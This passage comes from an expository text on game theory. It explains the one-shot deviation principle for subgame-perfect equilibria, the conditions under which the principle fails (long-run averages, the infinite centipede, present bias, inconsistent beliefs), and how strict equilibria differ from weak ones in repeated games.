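Removing all the deviations leaves σᵢ, and no step lowers the payoff. So σᵢ earns at least as much as τ, which contradicts the assumption. The other half of the theorem is immediate because no deviation from an SPE is profitable, including a one-shot deviation.

For example, if both players follow win-stay, lose-shift from the start at δ = 0.8, player 1's discounted total is 20. If player 1 instead defects in the first round and cooperates in the second, when the strategy calls for both to defect, player 1 gets 5, −1, 0 and then 4 in every later round, for a total of 14.44. Removing the second deviation changes the payoffs to 5, 0 and then 4 in every later round, which raises the total to 17.8. Removing the first deviation as well brings it back to 20.

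If a profile is not an SPE, the same procedure shows where it fails. Take two players using tit-for-tat at δ = 0.8 after a round in which both defected. Following tit-for-tat gives player 1 a payoff of 0 from here. If player 1 instead cooperates for two rounds and then returns to tit-for-tat, the payoffs are −1 and then 4 in every later round, for a discounted total of 15. Replacing the second cooperation with the defection that tit-for-tat prescribes lowers the total to 8.3. The second cooperation was therefore a profitable one-shot deviation by itself, one of the two found in the earlier check of tit-for-tat.

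Step 3 assumes that player i ranks the two continuations the same way at h as at h\*. Ray makes this an explicit condition, called consistency, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*: if a player prefers one path to another, the preference must not reverse at the point where the paths part. The proof also needs ties to carry over. If two actions tied at h\* but player i preferred one of them when looking ahead from h, undoing a departure could leave player i indifferent at h\* but worse off from h. This cannot happen with a discounted sum and a constant δ, because the payoffs before h\* are the same in both cases and the later ones are all multiplied by δᵏ.

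### Cutting an endless deviation short

In an infinitely repeated game a deviation may have no last departure. A player might plan to defect in every round whose number is prime, for example. The proof handles such deviations by cutting them off. Let player i follow τ for N rounds after h and then go back to σᵢ. In the running game a player's payoffs in any one round differ by at most T − S = 6, so the cut changes the total by at most

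6δᴺ + 6δᴺ⁺¹ + 6δᴺ⁺² + … = 6δᴺ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.8, play after the first 19 rounds is worth at most 6 × 0.8¹⁹/0.2, or about 0.43. A deviation that gains 0.5 therefore still gains at least about 0.07 if the player returns to σᵢ after round 19. The shortened deviation departs from σᵢ in at most 19 rounds, so by the argument for finite games, one of those departures is a profitable one-shot deviation. If the profile has no profitable one-shot deviation, then no deviation can gain 0.5.

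A deviation must be cut off later when its gain is smaller or δ is closer to 1. At δ = 0.8, a deviation that gains 0.01 is still profitable if cut off after 36 rounds, while at δ = 0.99 one that gains 0.5 needs 706 rounds. No single cutoff works for every deviation, but the proof requires only that each profitable deviation has one. Such a cutoff always exists because the loss from cutting after N rounds is at most 6δᴺ/(1 − δ), which falls towards zero as N grows.

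The general condition is continuity at infinity. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, defines it as follows, where z and z′ are complete records of play and uᵢ is player i's total payoff:

lim (t → ∞) sup { |uᵢ(z) − uᵢ(z′)| : z and z′ agree in the first t rounds } = 0, for every player i.

The condition requires the largest payoff difference between any two plays that are identical up to round t to shrink to zero as t grows. In the running game, this difference is 6δᵗ/(1 − δ), the gap between earning 5 and earning −1 in every round from then on. A game with a last round always satisfies the condition, because two plays that agree through the last round are the same play.

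Manea removes all the departures in a round at once, rather than one at a time. This matters when players choose from a continuum, such as firms that can set any price, because a deviation may then depart at infinitely many histories after a single round, and removing them one by one would never finish. The lecture slides *Dynamic Games of Complete Information* do remove departures one at a time, for discounted repeated games with bounded payoffs. Their argument also covers a continuum of actions if one first discards the departures at histories that play never reaches. Against an opponent who doesn't randomise, play passes through only one history per round, so at most one departure per round affects the payoff.

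Continuity at infinity is stronger than the proof requires. The cut deviation must not be much worse than the original, but it can be much better. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection*, prove the principle for games of perfect information under a one-sided condition of this kind, called lower semicontinuity. They also show that no condition on the distant future is necessary if each player moves only finitely often in any play of the game, as in an endless succession of people who each decide once. No player can then deviate infinitely often, so the argument for finite games is enough. Such a condition matters when a player moves infinitely often and payoffs in the distant future don't become negligible, in which case a suboptimal strategy can pass the one-shot deviation test.

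### How much work the theorem saves

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player has 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 decision points, and so 2³⁴⁹⁵²⁵ strategies, a number with 105,218 digits. Nobody could compare a strategy with all of these. The one-shot test needs only 349,525 comparisons per player, one at each decision point, which a computer can do easily.

If the game repeats forever and a profile's joint machine has four states, checking the profile takes only four comparisons per player. In the ten-round game, each comparison also depends on how many rounds are left, so checking the same machine takes up to 37 comparisons per player, one in the first round and up to four in each of the other nine.

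The one-shot deviation principle makes it easier to check a given profile, but finding an equilibrium can still be hard. Chess is the usual example. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that chess is finite, because a position that occurs three times ends the game in a draw, and that it therefore has an SPE. But no computer can carry out backward induction on it, because even one comparison per history is far too many.

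### One player's decision problem

The proof changes only one player's strategy at a time. With everyone else's strategy fixed, player i faces what Ray calls a "single player game". The others' current actions depend only on the history, which player i knows, so simultaneous moves make no difference. At each history (or state of the joint machine), player i chooses an action, which brings a payoff now and leads to a new history (or state).

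This is the subject of dynamic programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with decisions made in sequence. Its central tool is the Bellman equation, which for a player with discount factor δ reads

W(s) = max over actions a of [ u(a, s) + δW(s′) ].

Here W(s) is the value of being in state s, u(a, s) is the current payoff from action a, and s′ is the state that a leads to. A strategy is unimprovable if no one-shot deviation from it is profitable or, equivalently, if its continuation values solve this equation. The one-shot deviation principle is then the statement that an unimprovable strategy is optimal.

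Suppose player 2 plays tit-for-tat and δ = 0.8. In the first state player 2 is about to cooperate, in the second player 2 is about to defect, and player 1's current action determines the next state. If player 1 always defects, the payoff is 5 from the first state and 0 from the second. Cooperating once and then returning to defection would give 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 from the first and −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3 from the second, so player 1 should switch to cooperating in both. Always cooperating gives 20 and 15, while defecting once and then returning to cooperation gives only 17 and 12. Since no single deviation helps, always cooperating is a best reply to tit-for-tat from either state, even when compared with strategies that have longer memories.

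With discounting and bounded payoffs, the Bellman equation also yields a shorter proof of the principle. Let W be the value of an unimprovable strategy, and let any other strategy produce payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on while passing through states s₀, s₁, s₂. Because no single change pays,

W(s₀) ≥ u₀ + δW(s₁) ≥ u₀ + δu₁ + δ²W(s₂) ≥ …

After N rounds the right-hand side consists of the first N discounted payoffs plus a remainder, δᴺW(s_N). Because of discounting, the remainder goes to zero as N grows, so W(s₀) is at least the total payoff of the other strategy. The cut after 19 rounds relies on discounting in the same way.

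The chain of inequalities also gives the exact loss from a deviation. Each ≥ reflects the loss from one change of action, and the total loss is the discounted sum of these losses. In the win-stay, lose-shift example, defecting in the first round loses 2.2 (20 − 17.8), and cooperating during the punishment loses 4.2 (16 − 11.8). The total loss is 2.2 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 5.56, the difference between 20 and 14.44.

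This argument holds even if player i is wrong about what the others will do. *Sequential Games* (2026), a chapter in a game theory textbook, proves that in finite games, given any fixed beliefs about what the others will do after each history, three conditions on a player's plan are equivalent: it can be found by working backward from the end, it has no profitable one-shot deviation, and its continuation is best after every history. Equilibrium also requires the beliefs to be correct.

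The textbook also shows that if two strategies are both optimal after every history, then so is any strategy that follows one of them at some histories and the other at the rest. This is because working backward uses only the highest payoff available later, whichever action produces it. The result holds only while the others' strategies stay fixed. If player 1 switches between equally good actions, player 2's best reply may change, and the pair of strategies may no longer be an equilibrium.

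### Who proved which version

Ray credits the principle to the statistician David Blackwell, whose 1965 paper "Discounted Dynamic Programming" dealt with a single decision-maker. The idea is older for problems with finitely many states. Blackwell wrote in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) that Ronald Howard had already solved the discounted problem in a 1960 book. Howard's method is the one used above against tit-for-tat: evaluate a strategy, change the action in every state where a single change raises the payoff, and repeat until no such state remains. Stopping there is justified because a strategy that no single change can improve is optimal, which is the one-shot deviation principle for a single player. Blackwell's 1965 paper extended the theory to much more general sets of states and actions.

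Game theorists reached the finite version of the principle through backward induction. He and Sun (2020) trace that method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on games with alternating moves. Harold Kuhn gave it as a general algorithm in 1953, twelve years before Selten defined subgame perfection. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger observe that the equivalence between backward induction and subgame perfection is essentially a one-shot deviation principle, because the algorithm checks each decision while holding the player's own later decisions fixed.

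The name "continuity at infinity" comes from a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. Their main theorem is that, under suitable conditions, the subgame-perfect equilibria of an infinite game are the limits of approximate equilibria of the same game cut off after n rounds, with the error going to zero as n grows. This is a different result from the infinite version of the one-shot deviation principle. *A characterization of the perfect equilibria of infinite horizon games* (1985) extended their theorem to other notions of a limit. For example, grim trigger is not an SPE of a prisoner's dilemma cut off after 20 rounds. But at δ = 0.8 the most a player can gain by departing from it is 1 in the last round, which is 0.8¹⁹ or about 0.014 when discounted to the first round, so it is nearly an equilibrium.

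For infinite games, game theorists usually cite the one-shot deviation principle as Theorem 4.2 in Fudenberg and Tirole's 1991 textbook, which they state for games played in stages with observed actions. The usual finite version is a lemma in Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook. They reproduce it as the "one deviation property" in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (2001), for games in which players move one at a time. *The one-shot-deviation principle for sequential rationality* (Hendon, Jacobson and Sloth, 1996) extends the principle to games where players do not observe every move, so their beliefs about earlier moves also matter.

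According to Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, Sobel's 1975 work in dynamic programming used a condition that limits sudden drops in payoff at infinity, but Blair showed in 1984 that the one-shot deviation principle needs the opposite condition, which limits sudden jumps upward. Without this limit, a player might gain by deviating forever but lose the whole gain by stopping at any finite point, so no finite deviation would be profitable.

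## When the one-shot deviation test gives the wrong answer

A profile with a profitable one-shot deviation is never an SPE, so the test can err only by passing profiles that are not SPEs. Ray's proof assumes that the distant future hardly matters (continuity) and that preferences don't reverse along the way (consistency). Each assumption rules out one source of error. A discounted sum with a constant δ and bounded payoffs satisfies both, but other ways of valuing a stream of payoffs can violate either.

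### Long-run averages

To model very patient players, theorists sometimes replace the discounted sum with the long-run average, which is the limit, as n grows, of a player's average payoff over the first n rounds. (If these averages don't converge, the usual choice is their lower limit.) Suppose both players in the running game always cooperate, whatever has happened, so that each averages 4. A player who defects once gets 5 in that round and 4 in all the others, so the average after n rounds is 4 + 1/n, which tends to 4. No one-shot deviation is profitable after any history, so the profile passes the test, even though a player who defects in every round averages 5.

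The proof fails at the step that cuts an endless deviation short. Defecting for a million rounds and then cooperating averages 4 in the long run, the same as never defecting, so no finite part of the endless deviation yields any gain. Under discounting, each round of defection adds to the gain. At δ = 0.99, always cooperating is worth 400, defecting once 401, and defecting for ever 500. Multiplied by 1 − δ, these totals become 4, 4.01 and 5. On this scale, the gain from a single defection approaches 0 as δ approaches 1, while the gain from endless defection stays at 1. "Always cooperate" therefore fails the test at every δ below 1 and passes it only in the limit.

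The one-shot test also wrongly passes strategies that are more plausible equilibria than "always cooperate". In the game where a player pays 1 to give the other a benefit of 1.5, the payoffs are T = 1.5, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −1. If both players use win-stay, lose-shift, they return to mutual cooperation soon after any single change of action, so every one-shot deviation leaves the average payoff at 0.5. But a player who always defects alternates between 1.5 and 0, for an average of 0.75. Without discounting, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only if the benefit is at least twice the cost, a condition the one-shot test does not detect.

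Comparing loops instead of single actions fixes the test. If the joint machine has finitely many states, a player's best long-run average is the highest average over any loop through its states that the player can bring about, and only loops that visit no state twice need checking. When both players always cooperate, the machine has one state and player 1 has two loops, cooperating for 4 and defecting for 5, so the profile is not an SPE. Against win-stay, lose-shift with the running example's payoffs, player 1 has three loops. Cooperating throughout gives 4, defecting throughout alternates between 5 and 0 for an average of 2.5, and cooperating with a player who keeps defecting gives −1. Following the strategy gives the highest average, so the profile is an SPE under long-run averages too.

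The lecture slides *More On Extensive Form Games* give an example with a single player, who chooses a or b in every round and gets a payoff of 1 if the choice is a infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. The strategy "always choose b" earns 0. Changing it in any finite number of rounds still earns 0, so it passes the one-shot deviation test, although choosing a every time would earn 1. The game violates continuity because two plays can agree for any finite number of rounds and still have payoffs of 0 and 1.

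### The infinite centipede

In the examples so far, finite deviations make no difference to the player's payoff. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger construct a game where finite deviations make the player strictly worse off, but an endless deviation makes the player better off. Player 1 moves at odd-numbered moves and player 2 at even-numbered ones. At each move, the player can stop the game or continue. If someone stops at move w, both players get (−1)ʷ/w, for example −1 at move 1, 1/2 at move 2, −1/3 at move 3 and 1/4 at move 4. If nobody ever stops, both get 1.

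Suppose player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops, so that the game ends at move 2 and each gets 1/2. The test finds nothing wrong:

- At an odd move w, player 1 gets 1/(w + 1) by continuing, because player 2 stops at the next move. Stopping would give −1/w.
- At an even move w, player 2 gets 1/w by stopping. Continuing once and then returning to the strategy means stopping at move w + 2, for only 1/(w + 2).

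But player 2 would get 1 by continuing at every move. The payoff from stopping falls with each delay, from 1/4 at move 4 to 0.01 at move 100, so waiting helps player 2 only if they never stop. Comparing one step at a time therefore leads player 2 away from the best strategy.

The game has exactly one SPE, in which both players always continue. Player 1 never stops in an SPE, because stopping gives a negative payoff and continuing at every move guarantees a positive payoff. Player 2 can then get 1, the highest payoff in the game, only by never stopping.

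### Why only upward jumps matter

The centipede's payoffs jump at infinity. Stopping later and later brings the payoff closer to 0, but never stopping gives 1. What saves the principle is a condition that forbids such upward jumps and allows downward ones. In games with finitely many actions at each move, a payoff function u is lower semicontinuous if, for every play z and every ε > 0, there is a t such that

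u(z′) ≥ u(z) − ε for every play z′ that agrees with z in the first t moves.

This is what the proof needs to cut a deviation short. If z is the play that results from a profitable endless deviation, and ε is smaller than the gain, then following the deviation for t moves and returning to the original strategy is still profitable. The finite argument then finds a profitable one-shot deviation. Continuity at infinity also bounds u(z′) from above and requires the same t to work for every play, but the proof uses neither property. The theorem of Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger is even more general. It allows other definitions of which plays are close to each other, as long as the set of all plays is compact (roughly, it has no missing limits) and the set of plays through each point of the game is closed.

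In the centipede game, the payoff x from never stopping determines whether the one-shot deviation test gives the right answer for the profile in which player 1 continues and player 2 stops.

| Payoff x for never stopping | Behavior of payoffs at infinity | Is the profile an SPE? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | jump down | yes |
| 0 | no jump | yes |
| 0.01 | small jump up | no, it fails from move 102 onward |
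| 1 | large jump up | no, it fails from the start |

The profile passes the one-shot test in all four games. At x = −1 the test gives the right answer, although continuity at infinity fails because two plays can agree for a thousand moves and still have payoffs that differ by about 1. At x = 0.01 the profile is a Nash equilibrium, since player 2 gets 1/2 by stopping at move 2, but it is not subgame perfect. At move 102 stopping is worth 1/102, slightly less than 0.01, so player 2 would rather continue for ever. The same happens with any upward jump, however small, because 1/w eventually falls below it.

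A downward jump can leave a player with no best strategy. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 1 − 1/t if its owner drinks it in year t, and 0 if the owner never drinks it. Whatever year the owner picks, the next would be better. The one-shot test correctly rejects every strategy here. If a strategy calls for drinking the bottle in some year and again in a later one if it's still there, the owner gains by skipping the earlier date. If a strategy has a last date for drinking the bottle, drinking it after that date beats never drinking it. If a strategy never calls for drinking the bottle, drinking it in any year after the first is better.

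The one-shot deviation test needs no condition on payoffs if each player moves only finitely often. Suppose a different person decides at each move of the centipede, with the payoffs unchanged and 1 for everyone if nobody ever stops. If the people at odd moves continue and those at even moves stop, the profile is now an SPE. The person at move 2 gets 1/2 by stopping and would get 1/4 by continuing, because the person at move 4 stops. Everybody would be better off if nobody stopped, but no single person can bring that about. With only two players, the profile is not an SPE, because player 2 makes all the even moves and can change them together.

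Researchers have disputed whether such a condition is needed. Abramsky and Winschel (2018), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, prove a form of the principle without assuming continuity. They use coalgebra, a branch of mathematics that describes infinite objects by how they unfold. Their main example is the dollar auction, in which two bidders take turns either raising their bids by one cent or giving up, and the loser must also pay. They show that one bidder always giving up and the other always raising is an SPE if the prize is worth at least one cent.

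Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically*, object that Abramsky and Winschel's definition of an SPE compares the two choices at only one point at a time. It is therefore the one-shot test, and they show that it implies the usual definition when payoffs are continuous. The centipede supports the objection. Its profile ends the game within two moves from any point, as Abramsky and Winschel require, and satisfies their definition. Their framework assigns no payoff to a game that never ends, so player 2's profitable deviation does not arise. Their conclusion about the dollar auction also holds under the usual definition. Capucci and colleagues show that the auction's payoffs are continuous at infinity, because a player's losses grow without limit as bidding continues and are infinite if it never ends.

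### Players whose preferences reverse

Time-inconsistent preferences can break the test in a game with only two decisions. Suppose someone counts every future payoff at half its value, however near or distant it is. Abstaining from cigarettes costs this person 0.5 today and 3 tomorrow, when the craving is worse, and pays 5 the day after if they have abstained both times. The plans look different on the two days:

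| Plan | Value today | Value tomorrow, after abstaining today |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 0 | – |
| Abstain today only | −0.5 | 0 |
| Abstain tomorrow only | −1.5 | – |
| Abstain both days | −0.5 − 1.5 + 2.5 = 0.5 | −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 |

No single change to the strategy "never abstain" is profitable. Abstaining today and smoking tomorrow loses 0.5. Abstaining tomorrow loses 0.5 if the person abstained today, and 3 if not. But abstaining on both days gains 0.5 from today's point of view.

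The proof for finite games works only if an action that doesn't raise a player's payoff, as judged when he takes it, doesn't raise it as judged earlier either. Here, the loss of 3 from abstaining tomorrow counts in full when judged tomorrow but only half when judged today, while the reward of 5 counts half in both cases. Abstaining tomorrow is therefore worth −0.5 when judged tomorrow and +1 when judged today, so the preference reverses and Ray's consistency condition fails.

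Economists often model this present bias with the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where β < 1 further discounts every payoff that is not immediate. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008) study repeated games with these weights in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*. They call a profile that passes the one-shot test a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium. One can read it as an SPE among the players' successive selves, each of whom controls a single decision, much like the centipede with a new player at every move. Chade and his coauthors use "sincere SPE" for the stronger requirement that no player, given their current weights, ever wants to change any part of their future plan.

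Their example of the difference is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for T, R, P and S, where β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7. Player 2 defects against a cooperating player 1 in the first two rounds, they swap roles in the third, and both cooperate from then on. Any departure leads to mutual defection forever, except that if player 2 cooperates in the second round, both players cooperate from then on and player 2 avoids the payoff of −1 in the third round.

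In the second round, player 2 values defecting at 3.43 and cooperating at 3, and so defects as planned. In the first round, however, player 2 values the plan at 3.80 and the same plan with cooperation in the second round at 4. The profile passes the one-shot test at every history, but in the first round player 2 would like to change the planned second-round action to cooperation.

The test can give the wrong answer when a profile rewards a deviation with a better future. A present-biased player weighs the current round more heavily against the future than any earlier self did. If a deviation brings an immediate gain but a worse future, and the player doesn't want to make it when the round arrives, it is even less attractive to the earlier selves. Only deviations that bring an immediate loss and a better future, such as abstaining, can look better to earlier selves than to the player in that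 round. Chade and colleagues prove that a profile that passes the test is a sincere SPE if it has the "punishment property", meaning that no player gets a better future by departing from it than by following it. Replacing the reward for player 2's early cooperation with permanent mutual defection fixes their example.

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both have this property in the running game, so for them the one-shot test remains reliable and only the thresholds change. With β = 1/2, grim trigger passes in the cooperative state if

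4 + ½ × 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 1/3,

compared with 1/5 for players without present bias. The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift rises from 1/4 to 1/2, because the loss of 4 in the following round now counts as 2δ.

For strategies without the property, one can run the test twice, once with the weights 1, βδ, βδ² and once with 1, δ, δ², the relative weights that a player's earlier selves give to those rounds. If a profile passes with the second set, the ordinary principle implies that no plan for the later rounds beats following the strategy, and the test with the first set then covers the current round. Both examples fail with the second set. For instance, after abstaining today, abstaining tomorrow is worth −3 + 5 = 2 at full weight.

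Chade and colleagues also show that the distinction does not affect which outcomes are possible in a repeated game. Any path of play that a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium produces is also the path of some sincere SPE, because the other players can respond to any deviation by switching to the deviator's worst equilibrium. A smoker acting alone faces no other players, and the costs and rewards of abstaining are fixed, so the conflict between today's self and tomorrow's remains. The method also fails for future-biased players, with β above 1, because they need rewards for deviating instead of punishments, and there is no general way to arrange such rewards.

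### Hidden actions and beliefs

Where players cannot see past actions, there are few subgames, so the definition of an SPE imposes few requirements. Theorists instead examine each player's choice at every information set, a group of points in the game that the player about to move cannot tell apart. To compare actions there, the player needs beliefs, a probability for each point in the group. Bonanno describes the standard framework, in which a strategy profile together with such beliefs is called an assessment. The most widely used solution for these games, the sequential equilibrium of David Kreps and Robert Wilson, requires each player's strategy to be optimal at every information set given the beliefs, and requires the beliefs to meet a consistency condition.

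The counterpart of the one-shot test here changes the action at one information set and keeps the beliefs fixed. It can give the wrong answer if the player's beliefs at different information sets are inconsistent with each other. Suppose player 2 secretly places a coin, heads up with probability 1/2. Player 1 can leave with 0 or pay 1 to stay. After staying, player 1 learns nothing more about the coin and can either leave or bet on heads, which wins 4 if the coin shows heads and loses 1 if it shows tails. Player 1 plans to leave at the first decision, and also at the second if it is reached. Player 1 assigns heads probability 1/2 at the first decision and 1/10 at the second.

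Changing either action alone lowers the payoff. Staying and then leaving loses 1, and betting at the second decision gives 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5. But at the first decision, with a belief of 1/2, staying and then betting gives −1 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. As in the smoker example, the later action looks good at the first decision and bad at the second, but here the probabilities change instead of the weights.

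Requiring correct beliefs along the path of play would not rule this out, since player 1 never reaches the second decision by following the plan. What rules it out is a link between the player's own beliefs. The textbook chapter *Sequential Games* states this link as the chain rule for conditional probabilities. For games with observed actions, it requires a player's beliefs about the others to satisfy

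P(E | now) = P(E | later) × P(later | now),

where "later" is some future situation and E is an event that can occur only if that situation is reached. Players may form entirely new beliefs after something to which they gave probability zero, but must otherwise update the beliefs they had. In the coin game, staying is player 1's own choice and reveals nothing about the coin, so the belief at the second decision must still be 1/2. Betting there is then worth 1.5, and the one-shot test rejects the plan.

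Hendon and colleagues gave a condition of this type, pre-consistency, for games with hidden actions and showed that it is sufficient for the one-step test to work. Perea (2002), in *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games*, weakened it to "updating consistency" and proved that this is both sufficient and necessary. It is necessary in the sense that if the beliefs and strategies violate it, the test gives the wrong answer for some payoffs at the end of the game, though it may still give the right answer for the payoffs at hand. For example, if a winning bet in the coin game paid 2 instead of 4, staying and betting would be worth −0.5 even with a belief of 1/2, so leaving would be the best plan despite the mismatched beliefs.

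### "Weak" and "very weak" equilibria in games on graphs

Computer scientists study games in which players move a token around a graph for ever. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses where the token goes next, and the payoffs depend on the infinite path that it takes. In this literature the gap between finite and endless deviations has its own vocabulary, which Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, sets out:

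- In an SPE, no deviation is profitable after any history.
- In a weak SPE, no deviation that changes the player's action at only finitely many histories is profitable after any history.
- In a very weak SPE, no one-shot deviation is profitable after any history.

"Weak" here means that the definition considers fewer deviations, and it does not refer to ties. A player in a weak SPE may therefore have a deviation that gives a strictly higher payoff. In the one-player game that rewards choosing a infinitely often, "always choose b" is a weak SPE even though it gives the player 0 instead of 1.

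A very weak SPE is a profile that passes the one-shot test. Brice notes that every very weak SPE is also a weak one, a result that Véronique Bruyère and colleagues had published in 2021. This follows from the argument for finite games, which relies on checking every history. If one checks only the start of the game, the two concepts differ, as in the example of the box and its key.

Much of this work concerns mean-payoff games, in which a player's payoff is the long-run average of the rewards along the path (or its lower limit). Rewards in any finite initial part of the path don't affect this average, so a player who deviates for a while gains or loses only through the others' reactions. Some of these games have no SPE, but all of them have a weak SPE, which is one reason researchers use the weaker concept. However, a weak SPE is a reasonable prediction only if deviating players eventually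 return to their strategies, and a long-run average payoff gives a player who is gaining from a deviation no incentive to return.

Brice characterizes the weak SPEs of these games by giving each vertex a requirement, the least payoff its owner would accept from there. The procedure starts with no requirements and raises them step by step. At each vertex, it computes the lowest payoff the owner could get after each possible move if play from then on met everyone's current requirements. The highest of these payoffs becomes the vertex's new requirement.

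A small example from Brice shows the process. Player 1 owns vertex a and can keep the token there or move it to b. Player 2 owns b and can keep the token there or move it to c, where it stays. Both players get 1 if the token reaches c and 0 otherwise. At first, the requirement at b is 1 because player 2 can guarantee 1 by moving to c, while the requirement at a is 0 because player 2 might keep the token at b. In the next step, the requirement at b rules out keeping the token there, so player 1 can guarantee 1 by moving to b, and the requirement at a rises to 1. Nothing changes after that. The token therefore reaches c in every weak SPE, although it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to keep the token where it is.

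Brice uses this tool to show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a mean-payoff game has a weak SPE in which each player's payoff lies in a given interval. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but finding one is as hard as for any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. The main step of the proof shows that the final requirements always have a short description, so one can guess them together with a path and verify both quickly. The same problem for ordinary SPEs in these games is also NP-complete, so replacing the full definition with the one-shot test doesn't put it in an easier complexity class.

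Whether small amounts of randomness could close the gap between the two concepts remains open. Mean-payoff games may lack an SPE even when players can randomise, but János Flesch and colleagues have asked whether, for every ε > 0, there is always a profile from which nobody can gain more than ε after any history. The known examples suggest that players need only take some actions with a tiny probability to punish endless deviations. In the running game with long-run averages, suppose both players cooperate, and each defection triggers permanent mutual defection with probability 0.001. A single defection then lowers the expected average only from 4 to 3.996, but a player who defects in every round eventually triggers the punishment and gets an average of 0.

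## How to tell a strict equilibrium from a weak one

The one-shot test checks only that no player can gain by deviating once, so a profile passes whether a deviating player would lose 15 or nothing. A player who would lose nothing has no incentive to follow the strategy. An equilibrium is weak if any deviation leaves the deviating player's payoff unchanged, and strict otherwise. The distinction is simple in a game played once, but the usual definition doesn't work in a repeated game.

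### Games played once

Harsanyi (1973), in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*, a paper proving that almost all finite games have an odd number of equilibria, sorts equilibria by the best replies that each player has:

- In a strict equilibrium, every player's strategy is their only best reply to the others.
- In a weak equilibrium, some player has another best reply.
- In a quasi-strict equilibrium, every player uses all of their pure best replies with positive probability.

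Harsanyi called strict equilibria "strong" and quasi-strict ones "quasi-strong", and he called an equilibrium that is not even quasi-strict "extra-weak". Robert Aumann had already used "strong equilibrium" for an equilibrium that no group of players can improve on by deviating together, so the term can mean either in older papers.

Mutual defection in a single prisoner's dilemma is strict, since a player who switches to cooperating gets −1 instead of 0. In the entry game, "enter, accommodate" is also strict. "Stay out, fight" is extra-weak, because the incumbent gets 2 whether it would fight or accommodate, so accommodating is also a best reply, but one it never uses.

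A player who randomises in equilibrium is indifferent between the actions they use. Suppose a player chooses action a with probability p and action b otherwise, and that these actions have expected payoffs A and B against the others' strategies. The player expects pA + (1 − p)B. If A and B differed, the player could do better by always choosing the action with the higher payoff, so the mixture would not be a best reply. A and B must therefore be equal, and every other value of p gives the same expected payoff. The same argument applies to any number of actions. This is why Harsanyi writes the equilibrium conditions as equations between the payoffs of the actions a player uses, and inequalities between those payoffs and the payoffs of the other actions. There are no equations only when every player uses a single action, so every strict equilibrium is pure.

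In the equilibrium of matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, both players show heads half the time. Heads and tails then both give an expected payoff of 0, so a player who switched to always showing heads would do no worse. The probability must be one half because the opponent would exploit any other. The equilibrium is weak but quasi-strict, as Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) point out in *Survival of the strictest*, because both players use all their best replies.

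Now suppose player 1 can also pass, which pays both players 0. Passing is a best reply to an opponent who shows heads half the time. The equilibrium is not quasi-strict if player 1 never passes, but it is quasi-strict if player 1 passes half the time and shows heads and tails a quarter of the time each. More generally, *Bimatrix games have quasi-strict equilibria* (1999) proves that every finite two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, whereas many games, including matching pennies, have no strict one.

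### Why no equilibrium of a repeated game is strict

Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game in which each player has at least two actions is weak, because some player always has another best reply. If a player randomises at a history that can occur, that player is indifferent there. If nobody does, play follows a single path. Player 1's strategy still names an action for the second round in case player 2 departs from this path in the first. Since player 2 doesn't depart, player 1 can replace that action with another without changing any payoff.

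Even short games have many ties. In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, 8 of a player's 32 strategies earn exactly 0 against always defect. All 8 defect in the first round and again after mutual defection, and they differ only at the three histories that never occur. Two of these histories follow the player's own cooperation in the first round, so one could dismiss the ties there as a matter of notation. The third follows cooperation by the other player alone, and there the tied strategies have different plans, either to keep defecting or to cooperate in return. With three rounds, 262,144 strategies tie.

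André (2023) observes in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem* that most games biologists study have strict Nash equilibria, but that dynamic games, in which players respond to earlier moves, generally do not. Applied to a repeated game, the one-round definition would put grim trigger at δ = 0.8, where defecting lowers a player's payoff by 15, in the same class as tit-for-tat at δ = 0.2, where every sequence of actions gives the same payoff.

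### Strictness after every history

The usual fix is to apply the definition of strictness to one action at a time. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, call a profile a strict SPE if the prescribed actions form a strict Nash equilibrium of the augmented stage game in every state that the joint machine can reach, so every one-shot deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, on and off the equilibrium path. They admit that the name is "a slight abuse of language", since a player is still indifferent between the strategy and any other that leads to the same play. The anthropologist Robert Boyd's "strong perfect equilibrium" is much the same idea.

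The name makes more sense in the games it comes from, where players see only a noisy public signal of one another's actions. If every signal can follow every action, every public history has some chance of occurring, so a strategy that prescribes an inferior action after even one of them has a lower expected payoff. As Mailath and Morris (2005) note in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, strictness in every state is then equivalent to each player strictly preferring their strategy to every other one that depends only on the public history. A strict SPE of a game without noise meets the same condition in every state, though some of the states never occur.

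The size of the loss matters as well as its sign. A player's margin at a history h is the loss from the best one-shot deviation there:

mᵢ(h) = Vᵢ(σ | h) − max over a ≠ σᵢ(h) of [ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ(h)) + δVᵢ(σ | h″) ],

where h″ is the history that follows if player i plays a. An SPE has no negative margins. In a strict SPE all margins are positive, and in any other SPE at least one of them is zero. To tell the two apart, one runs the one-shot test as before and writes down the differences instead of just their signs.

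### Every deviation that changes play loses

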